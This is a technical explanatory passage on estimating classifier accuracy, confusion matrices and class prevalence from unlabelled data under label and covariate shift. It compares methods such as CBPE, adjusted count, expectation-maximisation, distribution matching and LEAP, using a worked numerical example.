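Adding an offset to the log-odds is enough only if the scores were calibrated on the source data. Otherwise, the correction can magnify the error. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.999 at 50% prevalence when the calibrated score is 0.99. That error is under one percentage point, but after correction to 1% prevalence the score is 0.91 when it should be 0.50. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 don't change, because their log-odds are infinite and the offset is finite. For these reasons, *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) rescales the log-odds as well as shifting them in its experiments on a standard set of small photographs.

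Temperature scaling can also leave a bias on the source data itself. Alexandari and colleagues found that the average scores after temperature scaling differed systematically from the true class frequencies, even on held-out data with the same class frequencies as the fitting data. Adding a constant per class, a method they call bias-corrected temperature scaling, removed most of the bias. For a yes/no classifier, this amounts to Platt scaling, an older method that fits one multiplier and one offset. The fitted offset corrects the scores at the source prevalence, and adjusting them to a new prevalence requires the second offset, from the formula above.

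### Estimating accuracy and the confusion matrix from scores

A case's calibrated score also gives the probability that flagging it is correct, without any labels. Confidence-based performance estimation builds on this idea.

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the mean confidence over all cases, where the confidence in an answer is s if the classifier flags the case and 1 − s if it doesn't. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) note in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* that a perfectly calibrated model's expected confidence equals its accuracy. On the example's source data, 47.5% of cases have a confidence of 0.947 and 52.5% have a confidence of 0.905, so the mean is 0.925, which equals the true accuracy.

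Accuracy is a poor guide when positives are rare, so Kivimäki and colleagues extended the idea to the whole confusion matrix. Their method, confidence-based performance estimation in the narrow sense, goes by the abbreviation CBPE. Each flagged case adds s to the expected number of true positives and 1 − s to the expected number of false positives. Each unflagged case adds s to the expected false negatives and 1 − s to the expected true negatives. Suppose a classifier flags three cases with scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and leaves two unflagged with scores 0.3 and 0.1. The expected counts are:

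| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3 | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Truly negative | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 |

Estimated precision is 2.3 / 3, the mean score of the flagged cases. Estimated recall is approximately 2.3 / 2.7, the flagged cases' share of the total score. Any other measure that depends only on the confusion matrix can be estimated the same way.

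The method also gives intervals. If cases are independent, the number of true positives among the three flags follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which counts successes in trials that can have different probabilities. Here the probability of three true positives is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432, of two 0.444, of one 0.116 and of none 0.008. Dividing the number of true positives by 3 gives the distribution of precision. For recall, Kivimäki and colleagues calculate the probability of every combination of true positives and false negatives, then add up the probabilities of combinations with the same recall. This is slow for large batches, where the ratio of expected values, used for recall above, is a good shortcut. In simulations the shortcut's average error was already below 0.001 with 100 cases, though they still advise the full calculation for batches under about 500.

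### CBPE on the example at 1% prevalence

In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 target cases are positive and the classifier flags 585. An analyst without labels runs CBPE with the scores from the source data, which are 0.947 for flagged cases and 0.095 for the rest. CBPE estimates 585 × 0.947 = 554 true positives, although there are only 90. It also estimates 9,415 × 0.095 ≈ 897 false negatives (calculated with the unrounded score), although there are only 10.

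| Measure | True value at 50% | True value at 1% | CBPE at 1%, source scores | CBPE at 1%, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.947 | 0.154 | 0.947 | 0.154 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | 0.925 | 0.9495 | 0.907 | 0.9495 |
| F1 | 0.923 | 0.263 | 0.544 | 0.263 |

With the source scores, CBPE gets the direction of change right only for F1. Precision falls sharply but its estimate stays the same, recall stays the same but its estimate falls by more than half, and accuracy rises but its estimate falls. The analyst would probably conclude that the classifier has started to miss positives and would lower the threshold, which would add false alarms when five in six flags are already false.

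The 95% interval for precision runs from about 0.93 to 0.965. It covers only the chance variation that would remain if the scores were right, so it does not reflect errors in the scores.

The correction from the first part of this section fixes all of these errors. It gives flagged cases a score of 0.154 and the rest a score of 0.00106, so the expected true positives are 585 × 0.154 = 90 and the expected false negatives are 9,415 × 0.00106 = 10. These match the true counts, so every measure is correct. The analyst has to correct the scores but keep the classifier's original flags, because software that flags again wherever the corrected score reaches 0.5 would flag nobody.

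The failure also occurs in the bell-curve version of the example, where the score varies from case to case rather than taking only two values, though the estimates are slightly better. False positives tend to lie close to the threshold, so when they make up more of the flagged cases, the mean score among flags drops. CBPE with uncorrected scores still estimates precision at 0.83 and recall at 0.43. Its accuracy estimate is 0.926, almost the source value.

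When prevalence rises, the errors reverse direction. At 90% prevalence, the two-score example has a precision of 0.994 and a recall of 0.90, but CBPE with source scores estimates them at 0.947 and 0.978. It also estimates accuracy at 0.939, which would be an improvement, but accuracy has fallen to 0.905.

### Difference of confidences

Because neural networks are often overconfident, Guillory and colleagues found that average confidence gives too rosy a picture of accuracy. They proposed to use only the change in confidence between the two data sets. Difference of confidences, or DoC, starts from the known accuracy on the source data and subtracts the drop in average confidence:

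estimated target accuracy = source accuracy − (source confidence − target confidence)

If a model has an accuracy of 0.80 and an average confidence of 0.90 on the source, and its average confidence falls to 0.85 on the target, DoC estimates a target accuracy of 0.75. Using average confidence itself as the estimate would give 0.85. Guillory and colleagues also tested a version that fits a regression from the drop in confidence to the drop in accuracy. This version needs labelled examples of other shifts, for which they used artificially corrupted photographs.

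The direct version of DoC assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same on the target as on the source. This assumption is weaker than calibration because it allows constant overconfidence, but label shift still violates it. In the example, the gap is zero on the source, so DoC gives the same 0.907 as average confidence, while the true gap on the target is −0.042. Under label shift, the error in each score varies with the score, so subtracting a single number from the average can't correct for it.

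Two later proposals make the correction separately for each predicted class. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes a version that subtracts an amount from each score that depends on the predicted class, so that a large class doesn't distort the correction for a small one. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) estimates the whole confusion matrix. It estimates precision by subtracting the drop in confidence among flagged cases from the source precision, and it does the same for unflagged cases. In the example, all flagged cases have the same score on both data sets, so there is no drop to subtract. The precision estimate therefore stays at the source value of 0.947, and the method gives the same wrong confusion matrix as CBPE.

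### Average thresholded confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates accuracy by counting the cases above a confidence cut-off instead of averaging confidence. Its method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), sets the cut-off so that the share of source cases above it equals the model's accuracy on the source data. The estimate of target accuracy is the share of target cases above the same cut-off. If a model is right 92.5% of the time on the source, the cut-off is the confidence that 7.5% of source cases fall below. Those cases need not be the ones the model gets wrong, as long as there are equally many of each.

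ATC doesn't need calibrated scores. For a yes/no classifier that flags at 0.5, temperature scaling doesn't change its estimate, because the confidences stay in the same order. ATC does need the share of target cases below its confidence cut-off to still equal the target error rate.

Garg and colleagues construct a simple case in which this holds exactly. Each input has one feature that always indicates the true class and another that usually does but is sometimes misleading. A classifier that relies on both makes mistakes only on the misleading cases. Among these, the share below the cut-off equals the share of mistakes, and no other case falls below the cut-off. If misleading cases become more common, both shares of the whole dataset grow equally and the estimate stays right. However, if the range of the reliable feature shrinks, ATC may overestimate accuracy.

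ATC can't be applied to the flag in the running example, because the flag has only two scores and no cut-off separates 7.5% of the cases. It can be applied to the bell-curve scores, where the cut-off falls at a confidence of about 0.69. Because the two curves have the same width, exactly 7.5% of the positives and 7.5% of the negatives lie below the cut-off, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 0.925 at every prevalence. The true accuracy rises to 0.9495 at 1% prevalence and falls to 0.905 at 90%. In general, ATC's estimate under label shift depends on the share of each class that falls below the cut-off, while the true accuracy depends on the share of each class that the classifier gets wrong. The way ATC sets its cut-off doesn't ensure that, within each class, the share below the cut-off equals the share the classifier gets wrong.

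### What the guarantee requires

There are proofs for both average confidence and CBPE. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, an earlier paper led by Kivimäki, showed that average confidence is an unbiased and consistent estimate of accuracy if the scores are calibrated. An unbiased estimate is right on average, and a consistent one approaches the true value as the number of cases grows. Kivimäki and colleagues later proved the same for the mean score among flagged cases as an estimate of precision, and for the corresponding estimate among unflagged cases. For recall and F1, they proved that the shortcut approaches the expected value in large batches.

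The proofs require that any two cases with the same score get the same prediction and that the scores are perfectly calibrated on the target data. The first condition holds for every classifier that applies one fixed threshold. The second matters more, because an analyst without target labels cannot check it directly. Kivimäki and colleagues say that no real classifier meets it perfectly, and they list covariate shift and label shift among the changes that typically make calibration worse.

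The condition is reasonable if the target data come from the same distribution as the source and the developers recalibrated the model on enough held-out cases. CBPE then mostly reproduces the performance already measured on the source data, apart from chance variation between batches.

Covariate shift is harder. A score that equals P(Y = 1 | x) for every x stays calibrated however the mix of inputs changes. A score that lumps different risks together, like the flag that treats heavy and light smokers alike, can lose its calibration when the mix changes. In a 2025 presentation, Kivimäki said that calibration typically deteriorates under covariate shift. PAPE, a successor to CBPE, is designed to prevent this. According to *Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation*, a documentation page from the monitoring software company NannyML, PAPE weights the source cases to resemble the target inputs,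 recalibrates the scores on the weighted cases and then works as CBPE does. It assumes that the probability of each class given the input stays the same, so it does not correct for label shift. In the running example, if the flag is the only input, 94.7% of the flagged source cases are positive under any such weighting.

Under label shift, uncorrected scores meet the condition only if prevalence hasn't changed or the classifier is perfect, because the formula changes the odds of every score other than 0 and 1. Corrected scores meet it if they were calibrated on the source and the analyst uses the right target prevalence. The main practical problem is therefore finding that prevalence. If the analyst in the example assumed a prevalence of 2% when the truth was 1%, CBPE with corrected scores would give a recall of 0.89, close to the true 0.90, but a precision of 0.27 instead of the true 0.154.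 The analyst could notice the error because the corrected scores would average 1.77% over the target cases, not the assumed 2%, and calibrated scores must average to the prevalence. Apart from 0% and 100%, 1% is the only assumed prevalence that matches the resulting average score, so one way to find an unknown prevalence is to search for the value that produces this match.

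## Estimating the new class frequencies from unlabelled data

Searching for the prevalence that matches the average corrected score is one of several ways to estimate the share of positives in a data set from a classifier's outputs. Researchers call this task quantification, and it doesn't require identifying which cases are positive.

### Why the flagged share is wrong, and the correction

The simplest estimate of prevalence, the share of cases the classifier flags, is usually biased. In the running example it is 5.85%, nearly six times the true prevalence of 1%, because false alarms far outnumber missed positives. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the two kinds of error cancel only when a third of the cases are positive. Below that prevalence the estimate is too high, and above it too low. The average score is an even worse estimate here, at 14.5%, because the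 scores were calibrated at 50% prevalence.

Write q for the flagged share and π for the target prevalence. Flags come from positives and from negatives:

q = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false positive rate

Solving for π gives the adjusted count:

π = (q − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the example, the estimated prevalence is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01. The classifier would flag 5% of a population with no positives, and each percentage point of prevalence adds 0.85 points. It flags 5.85%, so prevalence must be 1%. The formula only requires sensitivity and specificity to be the same on the target as on the source. It doesn't use scores, so it needs no calibration.

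Epidemiologists know the formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for screening tests. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, traces it to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck. George Forman introduced it to machine learning in 2005 as adjusted count. In 2018 Lipton and colleagues built black-box shift estimation on the same equation, and researchers now also apply it to language models used as judges.

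Tasche's *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) set a minimum standard for such methods. A method applied to the whole target population, rather than a sample, should return the true prevalence. Counting flags does not meet this standard, but the adjusted count does under label shift, provided sensitivity and the false positive rate differ.

### Small errors in specificity

When positives are rare, the adjusted count depends on a small difference between two larger numbers, in the example 5.85% and 5%. If the specificity on the target data is really 0.945 instead of 0.95, the classifier flags 6.3% of cases and the estimate rises to 1.6%. If the specificity is 0.96, the classifier flags only 4.86%, which is less than the 5% expected from false alarms alone. The estimate is −0.16%, and analysts usually set it to zero. At 50% prevalence, the same change to 0.96 would move the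 estimate only from 50% to 49.4%.

Even if specificity hasn't changed, the developers know it only approximately. If they measured it on 1,000 negatives, the false positive rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. This alone gives the prevalence estimate a standard error of 0.8 points, when the true prevalence is 1%. Chance variation in 10,000 target cases contributes a standard error of only 0.28 points, so collecting more unlabelled data would hardly help. The estimate would be negative about one time in eight. Reducing the error from the source data to 0.1 points would take about 64,000 labelled negatives.

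Setting negative estimates to zero also makes the average estimate too high, because it shrinks underestimates but not overestimates. Tasche simulated a weak score, with an AUROC of 0.76, at a true prevalence of 5%. With 100 labelled source cases and 50 target cases, the adjusted-count estimates averaged 10.5%, and 43% of them were exactly 0% or 100%.

The denominator, sensitivity − false positive rate, is the same as sensitivity + specificity − 1. Its square appears in the variance that comes from sampling n target cases:

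variance ≈ q(1 − q) / [n × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²]

With 10,000 target cases at 1% prevalence, the prevalence estimate has a standard error of 0.28 percentage points for the example classifier and 5 points for a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the classifier flags the same share of positives as of negatives, so the flagged share doesn't depend on prevalence and the formula divides by zero.

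Forman's remedy was to choose the threshold to improve the prevalence estimate. One version uses the threshold with the largest denominator. Another, called median sweep, computes an adjusted count at many thresholds, discards those with a denominator below 0.25 and takes the median of the rest. Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, tested 24 methods on 40 data sets with source prevalences from 5% to 90% and target prevalences from 0% to 90%. On average, counting flags was off by 26 percentage points, the plain adjusted count by 14 and median sweep by 5. On a data set of Dota 2 video game results, the plain adjusted count was off by 52 points and median sweep by 3. But median sweep was off by 42 points on a data set of nursery school applications, where the classifier's scores were extreme.

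### More than two classes

With several classes, the confusion matrix takes the place of sensitivity and specificity. Let C be a table in which the entry in row j and column i is the share of class i that the classifier assigns to class j. Let q be the list of shares it assigns to each class on the target data, and π the list of true shares. Then

q = Cπ, so π = C⁻¹q

Black-box shift estimation solves the same equations for w, the ratio of each class's target prevalence to its source prevalence. It takes its coefficients directly from the source confusion matrix. In the example the equations are

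0.45 × w₁ + 0.025 × w₀ = 0.0585

0.05 × w₁ + 0.475 × w₀ = 0.9415

and the solution is w₁ = 0.02 for positives and w₀ = 1.98 for negatives. These are the weights that Godau and colleagues' affine scaling needs.

The method works only if C can be inverted. If a classifier labels lions and tigers identically, their columns in C are equal, and the data determine only their combined share. When C is close to non-invertible, it magnifies noise, just as a small denominator does with two classes. Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, points out that each column is usually estimated from a few hundred examples at most, so small errors in it can become large errors in the estimated class frequencies.

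Negative estimates occur here too. In an example from Sipka and colleagues, a classifier correctly identifies 80% of the cases in each of two classes, then assigns every target case to the first class. Solving the equations gives frequencies of 133% for the first class and −33% for the second. Instead of inverting the matrix, they search among valid class frequencies, which are never negative and sum to 1, for those that make the observed predictions most likely. With two classes, this gives the same result as replacing negative estimates with 0 and estimates above 1 with 1. With more classes the result can differ, because the other frequencies adjust as well.

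Schumacher and colleagues found that estimating each class against all the others, one at a time, performed poorly. This approach can also break the label shift assumption. For the bank that sorts its customers' messages, "not a complaint" is a mixture of messages about lost cards, loans and other topics. If the proportions in that mixture change, so does the false positive rate for complaints, even though each kind of message looks the same as before.

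### Expectation-maximisation

The adjusted count uses only the classifier's decisions. In 2002 Saerens and colleagues published a method that uses the scores:

1. Take the source prevalence as the first guess.
2. Correct every target score to the guessed prevalence with the log-odds formula.
3. Average the corrected scores. The average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

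This is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general statistical procedure for data with missing information, here the true classes. In the running example, the guesses go from 50% to 14.5%, 6.1%, 3.8% and 2.8%. The guess is 1.4% after ten rounds and takes more than twenty to reach 1.0%, though each round is very quick to compute.

The procedure finds the prevalence that makes the observed target scores most likely. Tasche (2021), in *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift*, shows that this likelihood has a single peak if at least one target case is more probable in one class than in the other, so EM cannot settle on a false peak. The peak is at zero prevalence when the likelihood ratio, averaged over the target cases, is 1 or less. In the example the average is 1.15, but if the target specificity is actually 0.96, the average falls to 0.97 and EM estimates a prevalence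 of zero, as the adjusted count does. When the score takes only two values, the two methods always agree.

EM also treats the scores as true probabilities, so its estimate is wrong when they are miscalibrated. Suppose the example classifier reports 0.99 for flagged cases instead of the calibrated 0.947. The adjusted count is still 1%, because the same cases are flagged, but EM gives 5.6%.

EM averages scores in every round, so the bias that temperature scaling can leave seriously harms its estimates. Alexandari and colleagues found that EM with their bias-corrected scaling was more accurate than black-box shift estimation and a refined version of it. But Sipka and colleagues later reported that their likelihood method, which needs only the confusion matrix, did better than EM with the same calibration in most of their tests on photographs of similar-looking categories. *A Unified View of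 Label Shift Estimation* showed that, with many classes, EM needs the score of every class to be calibrated, not just the highest.

### Matching the distribution of scores

A third approach compares score distributions. Under label shift, the target score distribution is a mixture of the source distributions for positives and negatives, so the analyst looks for the class proportions that best reproduce it. Suppose 10% of source positives have a low score, 20% a middle one and 70% a high one, while for source negatives the shares are 80%, 15% and 5%. If the target shares are 73%, 15.5% and 11.5%, a mixture with 10% positives matches all three exactly. Real data rarely match exactly, so the analyst chooses the proportions that minimise some measure of distance between the mixture and the target distribution. With only two bins, split at the threshold, an exact match gives the same estimate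 as the adjusted count.

The number of bins affects accuracy. In Schumacher and colleagues' comparison, DyS, a matching method, was off by 6 percentage points on average with 10 bins, while a similar method with 100 bins was off by 11. KDEy avoids bins by placing a small bump at each source score and adding the bumps into a smooth curve for each class. With several classes, it places each bump at a case's full set of scores, which keeps information about which classes the classifier confuses.

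Matching methods don't need calibrated scores, since they compare the scores of unlabelled cases with those of source cases. But they can lose information if the scores are badly distorted. In *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) added a constant of up to 5 to the log-odds of every score, which leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. With eight equal-width bins, the largest shift moves every original score above about 0.05 into the top bin. Methods with equal-width bins became less accurate as the distortion grew, and so did KDEy. A version with the same number of source cases in each bin was unaffected.

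As both the source and the target data grow, each method below is consistent under label shift if a further condition holds:

| Method | Further condition |
|---|---|
| Counting flags | Misses and false alarms happen to cancel |
| Adjusted count | Sensitivity and specificity don't add up to 1 |
| Black-box shift estimation | The confusion matrix can be inverted |
| Expectation-maximisation | Scores for every class are calibrated, and they differ between classes |
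| Distribution matching | No two class mixtures give the same score distribution, and the distance is zero only for identical distributions |

None of these methods requires the full label shift assumption. The adjusted count requires only stable sensitivity and specificity, and the score-based methods require the distribution of scores within each class to stay the same. The condition on the distance excludes some published proposals, such as methods based on the cosine distance, which Tasche left out because they are not Fisher consistent.

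### Updating case by case

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes LEIP, a method that passes through the data only twice. It first counts the predicted classes of the most confident cases. It then takes the remaining cases in order of decreasing confidence, corrects each score using the current class frequencies and adds the resulting class to the count. Finally, it corrects the scores of all cases using the resulting frequencies and recounts the classes. Because LEIP uses only each case's top class, it needs a weaker form of calibration than EM. It gave better estimates than EM on two standard image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs.

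However, LEIP counts decisions, so it can have the same bias as counting flags. In the running example, where the score has only two values, the confident cases include every flagged case, and the first count is 5.85%. After correction to that prevalence, the probability that a flagged case is positive is still 53%, so flagged cases stay in the count and the final estimate is also 5.85%. Zhang and colleagues assume that the most confident predictions are nearly all correct. That is plausible for a good image classifier, but it is false in this example because only 15% of flags are correct.

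Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, modify EM by adding imaginary cases to every class in each averaging step, which steadies the estimates for rare classes. They adjust how many they add to each class from round to round. On image sets with 100 and 1,000 classes, this reduced the error of the estimated frequencies by up to 40% compared with earlier methods. A second version, for devices that can't store a large batch, updates the estimate after each new case. Its error was up to 12% lower than with earlier methods, but it becomes less precise when it adapts faster.

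### Intervals

A single estimate of 1% is not very useful if the data are also compatible with 0% or 3%. The usual way to get an interval is the bootstrap. The analyst draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and repeats the estimate on each. The range of the middle 90% of these estimates is a 90% interval.

A confidence interval for the new prevalence needs to come from resampling both the source data and the target data. Tasche simulated 500 target cases and only 100 labelled source cases, with a score that separated the classes well. The 90% intervals that treated sensitivity and specificity as known contained the true prevalence only 69% of the time for the adjusted count and 75% for maximum likelihood. Resampling both data sets raised these figures to 95% and 92%, and widened the adjusted count's intervals from 8 to 15 percentage points.

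In the running example, a 90% interval that accounts only for sampling error in the 10,000 target cases runs from about 0.5% to 1.5%. Including sampling error in the 1,000 source negatives widens the range to between 0% and about 2.4%.

Bayesian methods get intervals by treating both the prevalence and the classifier's error rates as unknown and computing how probable each combination is given the data. Kimura's estimator does this for the whole confusion matrix and shares information between similar classes, so data on cars can improve the estimates for buses when data on buses are sparse. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data. If the assumed similarities are wrong, they bias the estimate, but the bias fades as data accumulate.

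Igiraneza and colleagues do the same for two classes with a histogram of the scores. They compared their method, Precise Quantifier, with 11 others on simulated data, product and film reviews, and HIV sequences, for which a classifier predicted resistance to an antibody. In simulations where the classifier's AUROC was at least 0.86, Precise Quantifier gave the narrowest intervals, and they still contained the true prevalence as often as they should. Bootstrapped EM came second. Its intervals were about as narrow as Precise Quantifier's, or slightly narrower, on two review sets where the target sample was four times the size of the source sample. Its point estimates were often closer to the truth on the real data.

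### Does a more accurate classifier help?

Forman argued in 2008 that good quantification methods, which estimate class frequencies, can work with much less accurate classifiers because false positives and false negatives can cancel out or be corrected for. This would save the cost of building a better classifier. Barranquero and colleagues replied in 2015 that classification performance is crucial for trusting the estimates.

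Tasche's 2021 paper settles part of the question mathematically. For large samples, and with the source distributions known exactly, the lowest possible variance of an unbiased estimate is

π²(1 − π)² / (n × variance of the calibrated scores on the target data)

and maximum likelihood reaches it. A classifier that separates the classes better has calibrated scores closer to 0 and 1, so their variance is higher and that of the prevalence estimate is lower. For 100 target cases at 20% prevalence, with bell-curve scores, the standard deviations of the estimate are:

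| AUROC | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.64 | 20.0 |
| 0.76 | 10.2 |
| 0.86 | 7.1 |
| 0.92 | 5.7 |
| 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 1 (perfect classifier) | 4.0 |

The last figure is simply the chance variation in how many positives a sample of 100 contains, which no classifier can remove.

Schumacher and colleagues appear to contradict this. They replaced a default classifier with carefully tuned ones on 24 data sets. With two classes, tuning rarely helped, and the best quantification methods seemed to get slightly worse. With more classes, it helped most methods, especially EM, though that result comes from only nine data sets. They suggest that somewhat higher error rates might make the adjusted estimates more numerically stable.

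Igiraneza and colleagues reject the conclusion that strong classifiers bring little benefit. In their simulations, both the intervals and the errors shrank as the classifier improved, and they note that Schumacher and colleagues didn't measure interval width. The two results are compatible if tuning improved the classifiers only a little. In the table, raising the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76 halves the standard deviation, while raising it from 0.92 to 0.98, which would be a large gain from tuning, reduces it by only about one point.

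Forman is right that a weak classifier can give an unbiased estimate, and Tasche cautions that his own formula doesn't cover the small training sets Forman had in mind. But a weak classifier needs far more data to be as precise as a stronger one. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, it would need about 330 times as many unlabelled cases as the example classifier to reach the same standard error at 1% prevalence, even if both error rates were known exactly.

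## Estimating performance from the new class frequencies, and what unlabelled data cannot tell

With an estimate of the target prevalence, an analyst can rebuild the whole confusion matrix without any target labels. Under label shift each row of the source matrix only grows or shrinks with its class, so the analyst multiplies every cell in a row by that class's target prevalence divided by its source prevalence. In the running example these ratios are the weights from black-box shift estimation, 0.02 for positives and 1.98 for negatives:

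| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 0.45 × 0.02 = 0.009 | 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Truly negative | 0.025 × 1.98 = 0.0495 | 0.475 × 1.98 = 0.9405 | 0.99 |
| Total | 0.0585 | 0.9415 | 1 |

Every measure in the earlier table for 1% prevalence, including the precision of 0.154, can be calculated from these cells. Unlike CBPE, the method does not use scores, so it works on a classifier that outputs only yes or no.

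### LEAP

Volpi and colleagues call this rescaling S-LEAP. It is the simplest of a family of methods named LEAP, for "linear equations for classifier accuracy prediction". They treat the cells of the target confusion matrix as unknowns and write down everything an analyst knows about them under label shift. With TP, FP, FN and TN for the four cells as shares of all target cases, the example gives four groups of equations:

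1. All cells sum to 1: TP + FP + FN + TN = 1.
2. The cells for each predicted class sum to the share of target cases that the classifier put there: TP + FP = 0.0585 and FN + TN = 0.9415.
3. The proportions within each true class match the source: TP = 0.90 × (TP + FN), and three similar equations.
4. The cells for each true class sum to its estimated prevalence: TP + FN = 0.01 and FP + TN = 0.99.

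That makes nine equations for four unknowns, or (n + 1)² equations for n² unknowns with n classes. S-LEAP uses only the third group and the estimated prevalences. Its weakness, as Volpi and colleagues point out, is that the rescaled cells may not add up to the flagged share that the analyst can see. A second version therefore picks n² equations from all four groups. With two classes and an estimated prevalence q, its solution is

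TP = q × sensitivity

FN = q × (1 − sensitivity)

FP = flagged share − TP

TN = 1 − flagged share − FN

Adding TP and TN gives accuracy in closed form:

accuracy = 1 + q × (2 × sensitivity − 1) − flagged share

In the example, this is 1 + 0.01 × 0.8 − 0.0585 = 0.9495, as before. Specificity affects the result only through the prevalence estimate.

The third version, O-LEAP (for "overconstrained"), keeps all nine equations. It finds the non-negative cell values that sum to 1 and minimise the sum of squared errors in the remaining equations.

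With two classes, the three versions agree whenever the prevalence comes from the adjusted count and lies between 0 and 1, because the nine equations are then consistent. But Volpi and colleagues get their best results with KDEy, the matching method that replaces bins with smooth curves. They run it on a separate classifier, reasoning that the measuring tool should be independent of the classifier it measures. Its estimate can contradict the flagged share. Suppose it is 2% in the running example, when the truth is 1%:

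| | Truth | S-LEAP | Second version | O-LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 5.85% | 6.7% | 5.85% | 6.1% |
| Precision | 0.154 | 0.269 | 0.308 | 0.230 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 0.9495 | 0.949 | 0.9575 | 0.949 |

O-LEAP gives the closest estimate of precision but a poor estimate of recall. It weights all equations equally, so an error of 0.3 percentage points in the missed positives adds little to the sum of squares, although it is large for a class that makes up 1% of cases. The second version fails if the estimate exceeds 6.5%, because true positives would then outnumber flagged cases and FP would be negative. Volpi and colleagues handle such cases with O-LEAP's constrained search.

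Precision in the second version equals sensitivity × q / flagged share, so a relative error in the estimated prevalence produces the same relative error in precision. With 1,000 labelled source negatives, the 90% interval for the example's prevalence ran from 0% to about 2.4%. Across that interval, accuracy would stay between 0.94 and 0.96, but precision could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.37, which a single estimate would not show. In *Uncertainty-aware classifier accuracy prediction under prior probability shift*, Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2026) propose three methods that return a measure of uncertainty with each estimate. Two build on quantifiers and the third is Bayesian. They report that one of the three often best balances accurate estimates with good intervals.

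Such intervals still assume label shift. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) derives tighter confidence regions for the ratios of target to source prevalence, but states that the guarantee no longer holds if the distribution of features within a class changes.

### Three problems that solve each other

LEAP turns a prevalence estimate into an accuracy estimate. Moreo proves that a perfect method for any one of calibration, quantification and accuracy prediction could be used to solve the other two. "Perfect" here means correct on any set of unlabelled cases, and the proofs work by applying the method to suitably chosen sets.

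- A perfect calibrator gives the prevalence, which is the average of the calibrated scores. It also gives accuracy, if the user calibrates flagged and unflagged cases separately and averages the probability that each answer is right.
- A perfect quantifier gives calibrated scores. The user collects all target cases with the same raw score and asks what share of them is positive. That share is the calibrated score.
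- A perfect accuracy predictor gives the prevalence. In the example, it would report an accuracy of 0.154 on the 585 flagged cases, which means 90 positives. On the 9,415 unflagged cases it would report 0.9989, which means 10 errors, each of them a missed positive. The total is 100 positives, or 1%.

The other conversions chain these together. Real methods can't replace the perfect ones as easily. The adjusted count gives the correct 1% for the whole target population. When applied only to the flagged cases, where the flagged share is 100%, it gives (1 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 112%, although only 15.4% are positive. Selecting cases by their flag changes the distribution of inputs within each class, so the subset violates the label shift assumption even when the whole population satisfies it. Moreo still found that methods borrowed from one of the three fields were often competitive in the others.

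The equivalence of the three problems also means that if the available data aren't enough to determine the prevalence, no method can reliably use them to calibrate the scores or predict accuracy.

### Two explanations for the same data

Suppose the flag is the only input, and the analyst knows the source confusion matrix exactly and sees 585 flags among 10,000 target cases. Under label shift, sensitivity and specificity keep their source values. Under covariate shift, the share of positives stays at 94.7% among flagged cases and 9.5% among unflagged cases.

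| | If label shift | If covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, positive | 90 | 554 |
| Flagged, negative | 495 | 31 |
| Not flagged, positive | 10 | 897 |
| Not flagged, negative | 9,405 | 8,518 |
| Prevalence | 1% | 14.5% |
| Precision | 0.154 | 0.947 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy | 0.9495 | 0.907 |

Both columns contain 585 flags, so a larger unlabelled sample would measure the flagged share more exactly but would not show which column is correct. CBPE with source scores gives the right-hand column and is therefore correct if the shift is a covariate shift, in which case the rescaled confusion matrix is wrong.

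Garg and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose an analyst knows the full source distribution and the full distribution of target inputs. The analyst can then determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if some assumption leaves a single possible P(Y | X) on the target. The condition is sufficient because P(Y | X) and P(X) together determine accuracy. It is necessary because, if two versions of P(Y | X) are possible, a classifier that flags exactly those inputs more likely to be positive in one version than in the other has a different accuracy in each, and the analyst can't tell from the data which is right. So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Label shift and covariate shift each restrict P(Y | X) enough, but an analyst has to know which one applies.

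They illustrate this with two classes whose inputs follow bell curves with different centres, and a target population that mixes the same two curves in new proportions. Label shift would produce this mixture, but covariate shift fits the same inputs perfectly. Garg and colleagues state that the two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier. This is slightly too strong, because at one threshold the differences among flagged and unflagged cases cancel out and the error rates are equal, though precision would still differ.

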